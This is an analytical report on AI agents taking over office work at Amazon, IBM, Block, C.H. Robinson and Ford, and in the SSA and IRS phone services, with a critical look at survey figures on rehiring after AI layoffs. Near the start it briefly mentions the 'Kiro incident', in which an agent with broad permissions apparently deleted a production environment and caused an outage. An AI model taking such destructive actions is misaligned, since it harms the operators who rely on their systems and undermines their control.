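The layoffs have continued on a much smaller scale. On 1 December 2026, Amazon confirmed cuts in its books, Kindle, business-sales and human resources teams. The cuts affected fewer than 1,000 people, according to *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026). Amazon attributed them to organisational changes and didn't say that AI was replacing anyone, according to *Amazon Slashes More White-Collar Roles in Stores and HR Before Holidays* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

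The same week, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, outlined a new strategy for AI agents. Security and governance are a key focus, according to *Trust and security top of mind* (Kelly, 2026). One remedy for the permissions problem behind the Kiro incident would be to give each agent its own login, with fewer permissions than the engineer who starts it. Someone would still have to decide what each agent may do, and an agent allowed to delete a production environment could cause the same outage again.

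## What do the cases of IBM, Block, C.H. Robinson and Ford show?

People who think agents can replace office staff often point to IBM and the freight broker C.H. Robinson, which have reasonably good evidence for some narrow tasks. Skeptics point to Ford, which brought in experienced engineers after its automated quality tools fell short, though that case isn't about agents replacing staff. Both sides cite Block, a payments company that cut nearly half its staff at once. Its results are better than its critics expected, but they provide little information about its agents.

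### IBM's 94%

AskHR is the agent that IBM's roughly 270,000 employees use for personnel matters. It finds payslips, explains the sickness policy and writes letters confirming employment. When a manager asks, it can also transfer an employee to another team in the personnel system.

IBM's best-known figure for AskHR is 94%, but sources differ on what it measures. IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* calls it the "containment rate of common questions". *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO* (Shibu, 2025) describes it as the share of simple, routine tasks that AskHR has automated. HRM Asia's *IBM CHRO* reports that AskHR handles 94% of employees' questions entirely in the system, which would include unusual ones. If a quarter of all questions were unusual and people answered every one of them, AskHR could contain 94% of the common questions but only about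 70% of the total. IBM's own description is the narrowest, so it is the safest to rely on.

A question counts as contained if it never reaches a person, so questions that managers gave up on would normally count too, as with Fin's assumed resolutions. IBM also has an interest in the result because it sells the product AskHR runs on.

The remaining 6% go to human advisers. IBM organised them by problem instead of by the usual HR departments, so a manager who asks about a struggling employee may reach someone who specialises in learning plans. AskHR has about 2.1 million conversations a year. If 6% of those reached an adviser, advisers would handle 126,000 a year, or about 500 per working day. At an hour each, that would be full-time work for about 70 people, or more if the 94% covers only common questions.

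The transfers are better evidence than the 94% figure. AskHR handles at least 80,000 transfers a year almost without error, according to HRM Asia's account of a talk by Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of human resources. This is IBM's own claim, but mistakes would be hard to hide because an employee assigned to the wrong manager will usually complain. AskHR also cut the wait for an employment letter from as much as two days to about 30 seconds.

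### The years when AskHR did badly

When IBM launched AskHR in 2017, hardly anyone used it, LaMoreaux told Fortune (2024). IBM then forced employees to switch by closing the HR email address and phone number and telling 21,000 front-line managers that they could no longer go to their dedicated HR contacts. Satisfaction with HR fell from +19 to −35 on a scale from −100 to +100.

It later rose to +74. *AskHR*, IBM's history of the project, credits automation and generative AI, but also changes that let managers reach a live expert faster. So IBM had removed too much human help too early. The company says it would now start with a pilot.

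Nearly all managers use AskHR, but that is less impressive given that IBM gave them little choice for years. The recovery in satisfaction is stronger evidence that the service improved.

In May 2025 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told The Wall Street Journal that AI had taken over the work of several hundred HR employees. He said IBM's total employment had risen because the savings paid for more programmers and salespeople. Shibu calls the HR departures layoffs, but IBM didn't disclose when they happened. HR's operating costs fell 40% over four years, and IBM says only that AskHR "helped contribute" to this. Still, few companies have gone as far as IBM, which named the tasks, had an agent doing them in production and said roughly how many jobs it affected.

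### Why IBM's new hiring isn't a reversal

In February 2026 IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. Thubron called this a "stark reverse in strategy" in *IBM says it will triple entry-level hiring*. IBM made the decision "after finding the limits of AI adoption", according to the headline of *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs* (Fore, 2026).

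LaMoreaux described the new roles at IBM as "totally different jobs", so filling them would not reverse the earlier cuts. She said AI could now do most of what entry-level staff did two or three years earlier, according to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026). A junior developer used to spend 34 hours a week coding, while the new recruits spend time with clients or build new products. Her main argument was that a company that stops hiring beginners will later run short of experienced staff. It will then have to poach mid-level people from competitors, at a premium of perhaps 30%, and teach them how the company works.

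The change also looks bigger than it was because some articles have exaggerated IBM's earlier plan. Thubron writes that in 2023 Krishna expected AI and automation to replace about 30% of positions at IBM within five years. An earlier Entrepreneur headline, which Shibu's article links to, put the number at 7,800 jobs and called that nearly 30% of the workforce. But 7,800 is less than 3% of IBM's staff. It is 30% of the roughly 26,000 back-office jobs Krishna was talking about.

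Some of the new hiring does reflect the agent's limits, so AskHR has created some HR jobs as well as removing others. LaMoreaux has said she needs more entry-level HR staff than before AskHR, partly to learn to answer complex questions and partly to talk to employees who had a bad experience with the software. Fore similarly reports that new HR staff will step in where chatbots can't do the work alone.

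Constantz reports in *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era* that IBM declined to say how many people it would hire. Without the starting number, "triple" could mean several thousand extra jobs or a few hundred. IBM could also triple its entry-level hiring and still shrink overall. Its workforce fell by about 1% in 2025, or some 2,700 people. That autumn, Krishna told CNN he expected to hire more graduates, and a week later IBM announced thousands of job cuts.

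### Block's 4,000 jobs

Block owns Square, which processes payments for shops, and Cash App, which people use to send money, spend and borrow. On 26 February 2026 it said it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools had changed what it means to build and run a company and a much smaller team could do more.

Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune (2026) that the company's in-house agent, Goose, had already been in production for about 18 months and that output per engineer had risen 40% since September. If the 40% figure is right, Block could have kept its engineering output steady with 29% fewer engineers. It cut at least 40% of its staff, including many people who weren't engineers, so it must have expected further gains or also had other reasons.

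Block may have had other reasons for the cuts. It had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Dorsey also admitted that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic, as DL News reported. Critics often quote this admission, but in the same sentence he said the company had corrected the mistake in mid-2024. Ahuja also denied that the cuts were about "bloat". Their statements don't settle whether overstaffing explains the cuts, because a company that was still overstaffed could have made the same cuts and seen little change in its output.

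Ahuja's favourite measure, gross profit per employee, has this problem. Block expected it to double in 2026, from $1 million to about $2 million, according to Fortune (2026). Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of providing the service. If a company dismisses 40% of its staff and its gross profit stays the same, gross profit per employee rises by 67%, whether or not anyone uses AI. With the 18% growth that Block was forecasting at the time, the figure nearly doubles.

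### More code and a lower incident rate

In May, Block reported that each engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many changes to production code as in January. The figures come from the shareholder letter in Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US financial regulator. An agent called Builderbot was making 15% of the changes almost by itself, with a person deciding only whether to release them. If those changes count towards the total, the per-engineer figure includes work that no engineer did. And if Block lost 40% of its engineers, 2.5 times as many changes each would mean only 1.5 times as many overall. That would still be a substantial increase from a smaller team, though Meta's figures show that the amount of code can grow much faster than the number of useful features.

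Block also said that the rate of incidents after a code change fell by more than 70% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. This isn't directly comparable with the 40% rise in major incidents at Meta, which is a change in the total rather than the rate per change. Meta's rate per change probably fell too. Block hasn't published its totals, and it would have had as many incidents as before if it made about 3.3 times as many changes.

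Most of that quarter also came before the layoffs. Block says the rate kept improving in the two months afterwards, but it gave no figure. By June, agents were helping to write and review nearly all of its production code changes, according to Pulse 2.0's *Block*. That makes the agents' effect harder to isolate, because people were making hardly any changes without them.

Block has had outages since the cuts. On 26 May, a disruption affected Cash App's card transactions and payments between users, and engineers fixed it the same evening, according to Cash App's *Service disruption* (2026). Pingoru's *[Australia 🇦🇺] Service Disruption* (2026), a page from a service that tracks outages, lists several Square disruptions in September and October. But exactly a year before Block announced the layoffs, a faulty security certificate also stopped payments on both Square and Cash App, according to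 Square (2025). These incidents are too few to show whether the service has become less reliable. To make that comparison possible, Block would have to publish how many minutes customers were unable to pay.

### Block's rehires and profits

Few of the dismissed employees are known to have returned. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) reported about four by mid-March, one of whom said the company had blamed a "clerical error". Dorsey told Fortune (2026) that Block had left room in its headcount for mistakes in choosing whom to cut, and that it had made some. Four out of 4,000 is too few to call a reversal, though the count is early and covers only people who came forward.

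Block's finances have been strong. In the third quarter of 2026, gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier to $3.24 billion, and adjusted operating income nearly doubled to $923 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Block Shares Jump on ASX After Third-Quarter Beat*. The adjusted figure leaves out restructuring and some other charges, and with those included, operating income rose only 5%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes most of the charges to legal matters, so they aren't mainly a delayed cost of the layoffs.

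The growth began before the cuts. Gross profit was already rising 24% a year in the last quarter of 2025, and it rose 27%, 25% and 22% in the next three. 24/7 Wall St. probably overstates a little when it says that Cash App's lending drove the third-quarter improvement "almost entirely". Gross profit rose by about $580 million, but losses on loans and payments rose by about $240 million, according to the figures in CNA's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*. This leaves about $340 million, while adjusted operating income rose by $443 million. So roughly $100 million must have come from lower costs elsewhere, and the layoffs are the obvious explanation. Spending on product development fell 11%.

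An 11% fall is small for a company that laid off so many people. Block may have cut fewer engineers than other staff, or spent part of the savings on AI. The layoffs seem to have contributed to the increase in third-quarter profits without being the main reason for it.

When an analyst asked for evidence that the reorganisation was working, Dorsey pointed to how fast Block was shipping products, according to AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Block Inc Earnings Call* (2026). His main example was Buzz, which a very small team had built as a workspace for people and agents. Block plans to sell Buzz to other companies, so like Salesforce it now has a commercial reason to present itself as a success. The case does count against the prediction that a company will quickly fall apart if it loses nearly half its staff. But some of the damage from lost knowledge could take longer than nine months to appear.

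### C.H. Robinson's quotes and pickups

C.H. Robinson finds trucks for companies that need to move goods. Much of this work used to be reading emails and typing the details into a system. A customer might ask the price of moving 12 pallets from Chicago to Dallas on Tuesday. The company's AI agents read such messages, work out prices, enter orders and book loading times. The company said they had performed more than three million tasks by 2025.

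Some of this was work that nobody had been doing. Executives told investors that staff had answered fewer than two-thirds of emailed price requests, and that an agent now answered all of them, each in about half a minute. An extra quote can win a sale without replacing anyone's labour, so the number of tasks an agent does isn't a good guide to the number of jobs it replaces.

C.H. Robinson's annual reports show about 17,400 employees at the end of 2022, 15,200 a year later and 13,800 at the end of 2024. Headcount fell by about a fifth over those two years, but 60% of the drop came in 2023, before most of the agents were in use. The company had begun layoffs in November 2022 because demand for freight was weak. Later totals are harder to compare because it sold its European road freight business in 2025.

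C.H. Robinson's productivity figure is more persuasive. The company said that by late 2025 its North American road business was handling over 40% more shipments per person per day than at the end of 2022. Unlike gross profit per employee, this figure doesn't rise just because prices do. It would rise if the company dismissed idle staff, which probably explains part of the early gain. But that is less likely to explain gains that continued for three years while the company kept its customers.

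In the third quarter of 2025, C.H. Robinson's North American volumes rose slightly, while the Cass Freight Index, a general measure of US shipments, fell. Customers can easily switch freight brokers, so the company would have struggled to increase its volumes if its service had become much worse, unless it was also charging less. The company also says that agents that follow up missed pickups have cut wasted return trips by 42%. Truck operators could check this because they pay for the fuel. They would also know how long a driver waits for help when a warehouse turns the truck away at night and the agent can't resolve the problem. The company's figures don't include those waits.

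### Ford's 350 engineers

Over three years, Ford hired, promoted or rehired 350 experienced engineers after its automated quality tools fell short. Many reports recast this as Ford replacing its engineers with AI and then having to rehire them.

The 350 include people who had never worked for Ford and people who had never left. Only the rehired engineers could have been replaced, and some of them may have retired or resigned instead. Unlike the agents at IBM or C.H. Robinson, Ford's tools were meant to help find defects, and a tool that misses defects hasn't taken over an engineer's job. So the case doesn't meet the first test for a replacement, which is that an agent does the dismissed person's work in production.

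It does show that a company can be short of expertise without having dismissed anyone to replace them with software. Suppose a tool compares a new electrical connector with its specification and finds nothing wrong. An engineer with 25 years' experience may remember that a similar connector corroded after two winters and ask for a different seal. The tool could only catch this if somebody had recorded the old fault in a form it could use. Often nobody did, because they could ask the engineer. This lack of experience also matters for supervising agents, since a newcomer may not recognise a wrong answer either.

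Ford will also find out slowly whether the engineers have helped. It issued more recalls in the United States in 2025 than any carmaker had ever issued in a single year, but a recall often concerns a car designed years earlier. A bad decision about a seal in 2026 might not become visible until 2029.

### Narrow tasks and slow cuts

The four companies handed over very different kinds of work, or in Ford's case tried to get software to help with it.

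| Company | Work | When a mistake usually shows | Change in staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Letters, transfers, policy questions | Within days for a transfer, perhaps never for a wrong answer about policy | Several hundred HR roles, dates unknown |
| C.H. Robinson | Quotes, orders, bookings, missed pickups | Within days, when the truck does or doesn't arrive | About a fifth in two years, partly because of weak demand |
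| Block | Writing and reviewing code | At once if payments stop, much later for a hidden fault | More than 4,000 jobs in one round |
| Ford | Finding defects in vehicles | Sometimes years later | 350 experienced engineers hired, promoted or rehired |

The better-reported results come from narrow tasks whose outcome someone can soon check. Transfers and bookings have correct answers. If the agent gets one wrong, a manager or driver will report it, and the company can fix the cause before the agent repeats the mistake thousands of times. AskHR's policy advice is harder to check, because an employee who gets a wrong answer may believe it.

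Slower staff reductions also seem to go with better results. C.H. Robinson's headcount fell over several years, and Klarna's also fell gradually, mostly through attrition. A company that shrinks gradually can stop when the quality of work starts to fall. IBM is the closest to a comparison within one company. Managers' satisfaction collapsed when IBM withdrew human help overnight, and recovered as it improved both the software and access to experts. But the software was also much worse in 2018, so the speed of the change doesn't fully explain the drop.

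This pattern comes from a few cases, and Block doesn't fit it well. The company cut its staff abruptly, gave agents broad and difficult work, and has reported good results so far. Companies with easily measured tasks also have more successes to publicise. An agent that gives sound advice on complicated personnel problems might be as reliable as one that books trucks, but its reliability would be much harder to prove.

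## What do official audits show about public agencies that lost staff and added AI?

Auditors of public agencies can demand call records and listen to recordings, while outsiders studying a company usually have to rely on its own figures or on leaks. Two large US agencies lost staff in 2025 while automated systems handled some of their calls and chats. They were the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes. No official evidence shows that either agency cut staff because AI had taken over their work, and most of the systems were probably not language-model agents. But the audits show how many calls bots resolve and how misleading call statistics can be.

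### Why the staff left

The IRS had about 102,000 employees before the 2025 tax filing season and about 74,000 a year later. These figures come from the *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, attributes the agency's staff reduction to the president's executive orders and guidance from the government's personnel office (*Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications*, 2026). Most of those who left the unit that answers phones and letters took early retirement or a deferred resignation offer, according to *2026 Filing Season* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

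That unit finished the 2026 season with 16% fewer people than a year earlier. The Treasury had approved 3,500 new hires, but by late March the unit had only 2,239 of them, and fewer than a quarter of those were fully trained before the busiest weeks. The size of the hiring plan suggests that bots had not taken over the unit's work. The IRS had also put its AI strategy on hold indefinitely.

At the SSA, the number of employees available to answer the national phone line fell from 4,672 in October 2024 to 4,052 in June 2025, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). The agency was reorganising and had offered staff voluntary departures and early retirement. The audit gives no total for the whole agency and doesn't connect the departures to AI. The personnel guidance that TIGTA cites went to the heads of all executive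 departments and agencies, which is enough to explain the cuts, though SSA managers may also have expected the new phone system, running since August 2024, to soften their effect.

### Mostly older technology

| System | In use since | What it does | Language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS collection chatbot | December 2021 | Gives prepared replies about tax debts and notices | No |
| IRS voicebots | January 2022, on collection lines | Answer common questions; some set up payment plans | Not stated |
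| SSA phone chatbot | Phone system in use since August 2024 | Answers 74 common questions | Not stated |
| IRS research tool | February 2026 | Helps employees find answers in the IRS manual | Not stated, but likely |

The IRS voicebots that set up payment plans come closest to being agents because they can change a taxpayer's account, although ordinary scripted phone software can do this too. The SSA's chatbot is conversational, but it answers only 74 questions, so it may simply match what a caller says to a prepared reply. Employees who use the IRS research tool decide what to tell the taxpayer.

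So the results below are weak evidence about how well a good language-model agent would do in 2026, but better evidence about what happens to callers when a bot can't help and fewer people are available to take over.

### Social Security's waiting times

The SSA's national line received 93.5 million calls in the year to September 2025. Automation handled 37% and employees 35%. About 25 million calls ended without service because callers hung up, missed a callback or found the lines full. Some callers never got the callback they were offered, because the agency cancelled any still outstanding at the end of the day.

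The inspector general found that the SSA's published figures were accurate and that its phone service had improved. The agency served 65% more callers than the year before, but automated calls rose by about 31 million while the total rose by about 27 million, so employees apparently served fewer people. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures came from a different phone system and the auditors didn't check them. Until April 2025, the SSA also counted each automated response as a separate call, so a caller who asked about two things counted twice.

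The agency's main measure of phone waits, the average speed of answer, fell from 27.9 minutes to 15.9, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). This average counts callers who accept the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. The 23.8 million people who received callbacks waited 108.6 minutes on average, and another 9.3 million stayed on the line until an employee answered. Including both callback waits and time on hold, the average wait to reach an employee was about 94 minutes.

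Waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than waiting on hold, so the 94-minute figure overstates the inconvenience. But the figure is a much better guide to how soon a caller can talk to someone about a missing payment. The SSA stopped publishing callback waits in July 2025.

Service improved during the year, even on the less favorable measures. The average callback wait fell from 2 hours 32 minutes in January to 1 hour 2 minutes in September, and the wait for callers who stayed on hold fell from 1 hour 40 minutes to 19 minutes. January was unusually busy because a new law had changed the benefits of more than 3 million people, so staff cuts probably weren't the main reason for that month's long waits.

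Some of the later improvement came from adding people. In July, the SSA began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the national line, which gave the line more staff than in October. The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. On those days, the borrowed employees couldn't serve visitors or do their other field-office work. The SSA said it found no major problems in the field offices, but the inspector general didn't check.

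### How the figures can improve while service gets worse

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 calls a day. Employees answer 600 of them after an average wait of 20 minutes, and the other 400 callers hang up. The agency then loses a third of its phone staff, so employees can answer only 400 calls a day. It also introduces a bot and callbacks.

The bot ends 300 calls. It gives 100 of these callers what they need and reads the other 200 an answer to the wrong question, but the agency counts all 300 as answered. Of the 400 people who reach an employee, 100 wait on hold for 40 minutes and 300 accept a callback, which comes after 90 minutes. The remaining 300 callers hang up.

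| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Published share of calls answered | 60% | 70% |
| Published average wait | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Callers who got help | 600 | 500 |
| Actual average wait for an employee | 20 minutes | 78 minutes |

The published wait is 10 minutes because the agency divides the 4,000 minutes people spent on hold by all 400 callers who reached an employee. Including the callback waits brings the total to 31,000 minutes, or about 78 per caller.

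Repeat calls make the published figures look even better. If the 200 people who got useless answers call again the next day and the bot ends their calls again, the agency will count 400 answered calls for 200 unsolved problems. Every number it publishes could still be accurate by its own definition, so an audit that only checks the arithmetic may find nothing wrong.

### The IRS voicebots' 17%

GAO found that automation answered 4.8 million (41%) of the 11.7 million calls the IRS answered in the 2026 filing season. Voicebots handled nearly all of the automated calls. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reported that the bots received 27.6 million calls and completed 17%, or about 4.7 million. The two reports probably describe mostly the same calls, though they may not cover exactly the same phone lines. The 41% figure leaves out the many calls that a bot received but did not complete. About 46%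 of the bots' callers were transferred to the queue for an employee, and roughly 14% were disconnected or hung up.

Automation's share of answered calls had been 34% the year before. It rose mainly because employees answered fewer calls, 6.9 million, down from 8.9 million, while automation answered only about 300,000 more. If employees had still answered 8.9 million calls, automation's share would have been 35%.

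The average wait on the IRS's main group of phone lines rose from 3 minutes to 8. The agency reported that employees had answered 73% of calls, beating its target of 70%, but it had lowered that target from 85%. It based the 73% only on calls that the phone system sent to the queue for an employee, and it counted some recorded information messages as answered calls.

TIGTA's *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026) uses a broader measure, the share of all call attempts during opening hours in which the caller got help from a person or from automation. By the end of February, this was 44%, compared with 30% a year earlier. The earlier figure excluded calls handled by the new voicebots, so the apparent improvement may not be real. Employees alone answered 27% of the attempts in 2026.

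### Letters, returns and people with problems

The longer waits at the IRS were partly deliberate. The same employees answer phones and letters, and in the 2025 season they spent more than a million hours waiting for calls. Collins had recommended accepting slower phone service so employees could answer more letters. In 2026 the time they spent waiting for calls fell to about 333,000 hours. GAO found that the backlog of letters fell from 7.6 million to 6.8 million, and the share that was late fell from 64% to 59%.

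However, the Taxpayer Advocate Service's count of returns and cases needing manual work rose from 9 million to 10.5 million. Part of the increase may have come from how the IRS automated paper returns. Employees who typed in returns could correct certain problems as they went, but contractors who scan returns can't, so another employee has to fix those problems later. The number of returns waiting on paper fell slightly, while the number suspended during processing rose from 3.4 million to 5.4 million. Scanning can explain only some of these suspensions, because identity theft and other problems also cause them.

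Most taxpayers noticed little of this. The IRS processed about 98% of the returns it received, the same share as the year before, and Collins said the agency had performed better than expected. The problems mainly affected people who needed to talk to an employee. On the line for payment plans, 31% of callers reached one, after an average wait of 45 minutes. On the line for confirming identity so that the IRS can release a refund, only 19% got through.

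Some of the delays began long before the cuts. The IRS took an average of 600 days to close identity theft victims' cases in the 2026 financial year, down from 676 days in 2024.

### Wrong answers from bots and people

TIGTA tested the IRS collection chatbot in March 2025. It typed in 53 search terms, and for 44 of them the bot either failed to recognise the term or gave an inadequate answer. "Debit card" returned only the opening menu, and some terms produced computer code. The bot did much better when testers clicked through its menus, where 29 of 206 routes had broken links or answers that needed improvement. A language model would probably be much better at understanding what people type. TIGTA chose the terms itself, so the 83% failure rate is not an estimate of how often the bot failed real taxpayers.

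Neither TIGTA's chatbot audit nor the SSA inspector general's report tested whether the agencies' phone bots gave correct answers. A fair test would also need to compare the bots with human employees, who make mistakes too. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recorded calls to IRS employees from February to May 2025. Employees gave inaccurate information in 14 of the calls, and 52 calls had some service problem, such as a wrong answer, a long hold or a dropped call.

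TIGTA's chatbot audit found that 54% of the collection department's 635,684 recorded live chats in 2023 and 2024 went unresolved. Readers can learn little about AI from this figure, because the chats were with employees, or attempts to reach one, and took place before the staff cuts. The records were also poor. One showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed three. Some chats were counted as resolved when the employee had only referred the taxpayer to another department.

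The audits don't show how often people contacted either agency again after using a bot. In the SSA's survey, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their problem at the first contact, but callers who dealt only with automation didn't get the survey. The IRS told the Taxpayer Advocate Service that it collects survey answers from users of its chatbots and voicebots, according to the service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*. Yet IRS officials told TIGTA that they did not collect or review answers from the collection chatbot's survey. The statement to the Taxpayer Advocate Service may have referred to other bots.

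### What the agencies changed

The Social Security Administration (SSA) welcomed its audit in a press release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). SSA commissioner Frank Bisignano told Fox News that the agency had worked out how to use "technology, process engineering, and human capital". That description is fair, since the SSA expanded automation that year and then moved about 1,000 people to the phones.

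The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations on its chat systems. It said it had fixed the chatbot's broken links and inadequate answers, and had asked its supplier to let Spanish-speaking users type questions, as English speakers already could. It also said it had begun formal performance reviews of employees who handle live chats.

In January 2026, the IRS replaced its old measure of phone service with one that also includes live chats. This barely changed the result for the 2026 season, which was 72.5% under the old formula and 72.6% under the new one. The agency planned to introduce a broader measure that includes letters by October. Collins's office also asked for a measure of whether chatbots and voicebots solve people's problems, but the IRS replied that it already had surveys.

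## How often are the cuts reversed, and do they save money?

Nobody keeps an official count of companies that cut jobs because of AI and later restored them by withdrawing redundancies, rehiring the same people or hiring others for the same work. The available figures come mostly from surveys, and the usual result is that about a third of employers who made such cuts have since rehired. That is believable as a share of employers, but the share of jobs restored is probably much smaller. The evidence on whether the cuts saved money is even weaker.

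### What employers told the survey firms

The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed about 2,000 US hiring managers in 2026. Its *Navigating the AI era* says 32% of those "who eliminated positions after implementing AI" have since added them back. But Thubron's *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* says 32% of all US hiring managers cut a role and then rehired for it. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* uses both versions. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* adds to the confusion by saying "3 in 10 employers" cut positions and later restored them.

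The narrower version is much more likely. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that only 14% of respondents to a 2026 survey said AI had reduced their organisation's headcount in the past year. If 14% of Robert Half's managers had made such cuts, the 32% who reversed one would be about 90 of 280 managers, or less than 5% of everyone surveyed. The share was 34% in a Canadian version of the survey, with 1,365 managers, according to HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*.

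Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, has published two surveys that people often treat as one. For *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), Orgvue paid the research firm Vitreous World to survey 1,163 senior leaders at fairly large organisations in eight countries and territories in February and March 2025. Of the leaders surveyed, 39% had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of that group, or about 21% of everyone surveyed, admitted wrong decisions about the redundancies. They didn't necessarily think the whole cut was a mistake, because a leader who cut 50 jobs and regretted five of them could honestly have given the same answer.

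Orgvue and Watermelon Research surveyed 300 US managers in human resources (HR) in September 2025 for *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026). Of the organisations that had made redundancies because they expected AI to save money, 32% had to rehire. Orgvue doesn't say how many organisations had made such redundancies. If 39% of the 300 had, as in the earlier survey, the 32% would be about 37 organisations. Sampling error alone could then put the true share anywhere from 24% to 40%, so the exact match with Robert Half's figure is partly luck.

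Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) reports much more rehiring. Careerminds sells outplacement, which helps laid-off people find new jobs. It surveyed 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. The survey ran for three days in February 2026, according to Innovative Human Capital. Of the organisations, 35.6% had rehired for more than half of the roles they cut, and another 32.7% had rehired for between a quarter and a half. If every organisation had cut the same number of jobs, this would mean at least 26% of those jobs were refilled.

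That seems high. More than three-quarters of Careerminds' respondents said their organisation had laid people off because of technology such as AI. In Orgvue's September survey, however, 74% gave the economy or restructuring as the main reason for redundancies. Both results can be accurate if AI was often a secondary reason. In that case, many of the jobs Careerminds counted may have come back for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a recovery in sales.

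Press coverage made the regret look stronger too. CPA Practice Advisor's headline, *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds*, combines the 41.2% who would definitely do things differently with the 50.3% who would make selective changes, such as cutting different roles. Only 8.4% would change nothing, but few managers would say that about any large project.

### Workers and payroll records

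In a 2026 survey, 19.1% of US respondents said they had lost a job to AI and that the employer had later asked them back, according to ETV Bharat's *AI के भरोसे कंपनियों ने की छंटनी* (2026). The figure for the US and Britain together was 16%. SHL, which sells tests for job applicants, paid Propeller Insights to survey more than 1,000 workers in each country in June and July 2026, according to People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI are asked*.

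The 19.1% figure can't be right as a share of all American workers. There are roughly 160 million of them, so it would mean about 30 million people. US employers made 1.9 million layoffs and discharges for all reasons in March 2026, according to official figures quoted by Gallup, or about 23 million a year at that rate. SHL may have surveyed a narrower group, or respondents may have understood "replaced by AI" very loosely. Workers who were invited back also may not have returned, though only 6.6% of US workers said they would refuse under any circumstances. About half would want a significant pay rise.

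Visier, which sells software for analysing staff data, examined employers' records on 2.4 million employees at 142 large organisations for *Layoff Boomerangs*. It found that employers had rehired about 5.3% of the people they laid off. The data run from 2018 to 2024 and cover returns within 15 months, according to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*.

Visier's 5.3% figure covers layoffs for any reason, and its data end before most of the cuts that employers have blamed on AI. It also leaves out jobs that a company later gave to someone new. The rate had been fairly stable since 2018 and then rose a little. Andrea Derler, a researcher at Visier, said it was hard to tell why, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). The figure is most useful as a baseline, because companies regretted some layoffs long before they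 had AI agents.

### A third of companies, a few percent of jobs

These figures can't be averaged or ranked, because each is a share of something different.

| Source | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Half | Managers who had cut roles after adopting AI | 32% restored them |
| Orgvue, September 2025 | Organisations that made redundancies to save money with AI | 32% had to rehire |
| Careerminds | Organisations that made AI-related layoffs | 35.6% refilled more than half the roles |
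| SHL | US workers in the survey | 19.1% say they lost a job to AI and were asked back |
| Visier | People laid off for any reason | 5.3% returned to the same employer |

Suppose 300 companies each cut ten jobs because of AI, and each job has a 4% chance of coming back. The chance that a company restores none of its ten jobs is 0.96 multiplied by itself ten times, or 66%. So about 100 of the 300 companies will restore at least one job, but only about 120 of the 3,000 jobs will return. If former employees fill 50 of those jobs, a survey of companies would show that about a third had rehired, while payroll records like Visier's would show that 1.7% of the dismissed workers had returned.

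The size of the cuts also matters. If each company had cut 100 jobs, and each job independently had the same 4% chance of being restored, 98% of the companies would restore at least one. In practice, a company that misjudged one support role has probably misjudged others, so the restored jobs would be concentrated in fewer companies. But a large employer can still easily count as having reversed its cuts after refilling a handful of posts.

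The results from Robert Half and Orgvue could therefore be true even if very few jobs came back, but Careerminds' result could be true in that case only if the organisations that rehired had made much smaller cuts than the others.

### Why managers brought roles back

Robert Half asked the managers who had restored roles why they did so, and let them give more than one reason. According to People Matters' *AI layoffs backfire*, 40% said the job needed knowledge of the organisation that AI didn't have, 38% said they had needed more supervision or quality checks than they expected, and 35% said productivity had improved less than they hoped. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* presents these as the answers of all 2,000 managers, which would make the problems look far more common than they were.

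Finance managers were the most likely to have rehired, at 44%. In a finance department, the missing knowledge might be that one large customer always pays late in August because its head office closes. An employee who knew this would wait two weeks, while an agent with only the invoice and the due date would send a final demand. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told Fast Company, which People Matters used as its source, that organisations can underestimate how their employees work when they decide which roles AI can replace.

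Visier's records fit this explanation. High performers returned at 2.2 times the rate of other laid-off employees, and managers were also more likely than others to come back. But companies might prefer to rehire good people whenever they have a vacancy, so the pattern doesn't prove that they missed these employees' knowledge.

ETV Bharat adds two reasons for restoring roles that many other reports left out. They are managing relationships and growing demand for the company's products or services, each at 39%. Growing demand isn't a failure of AI. If an agent helps a company handle twice as many orders, the company may need to restore a role because the software worked.

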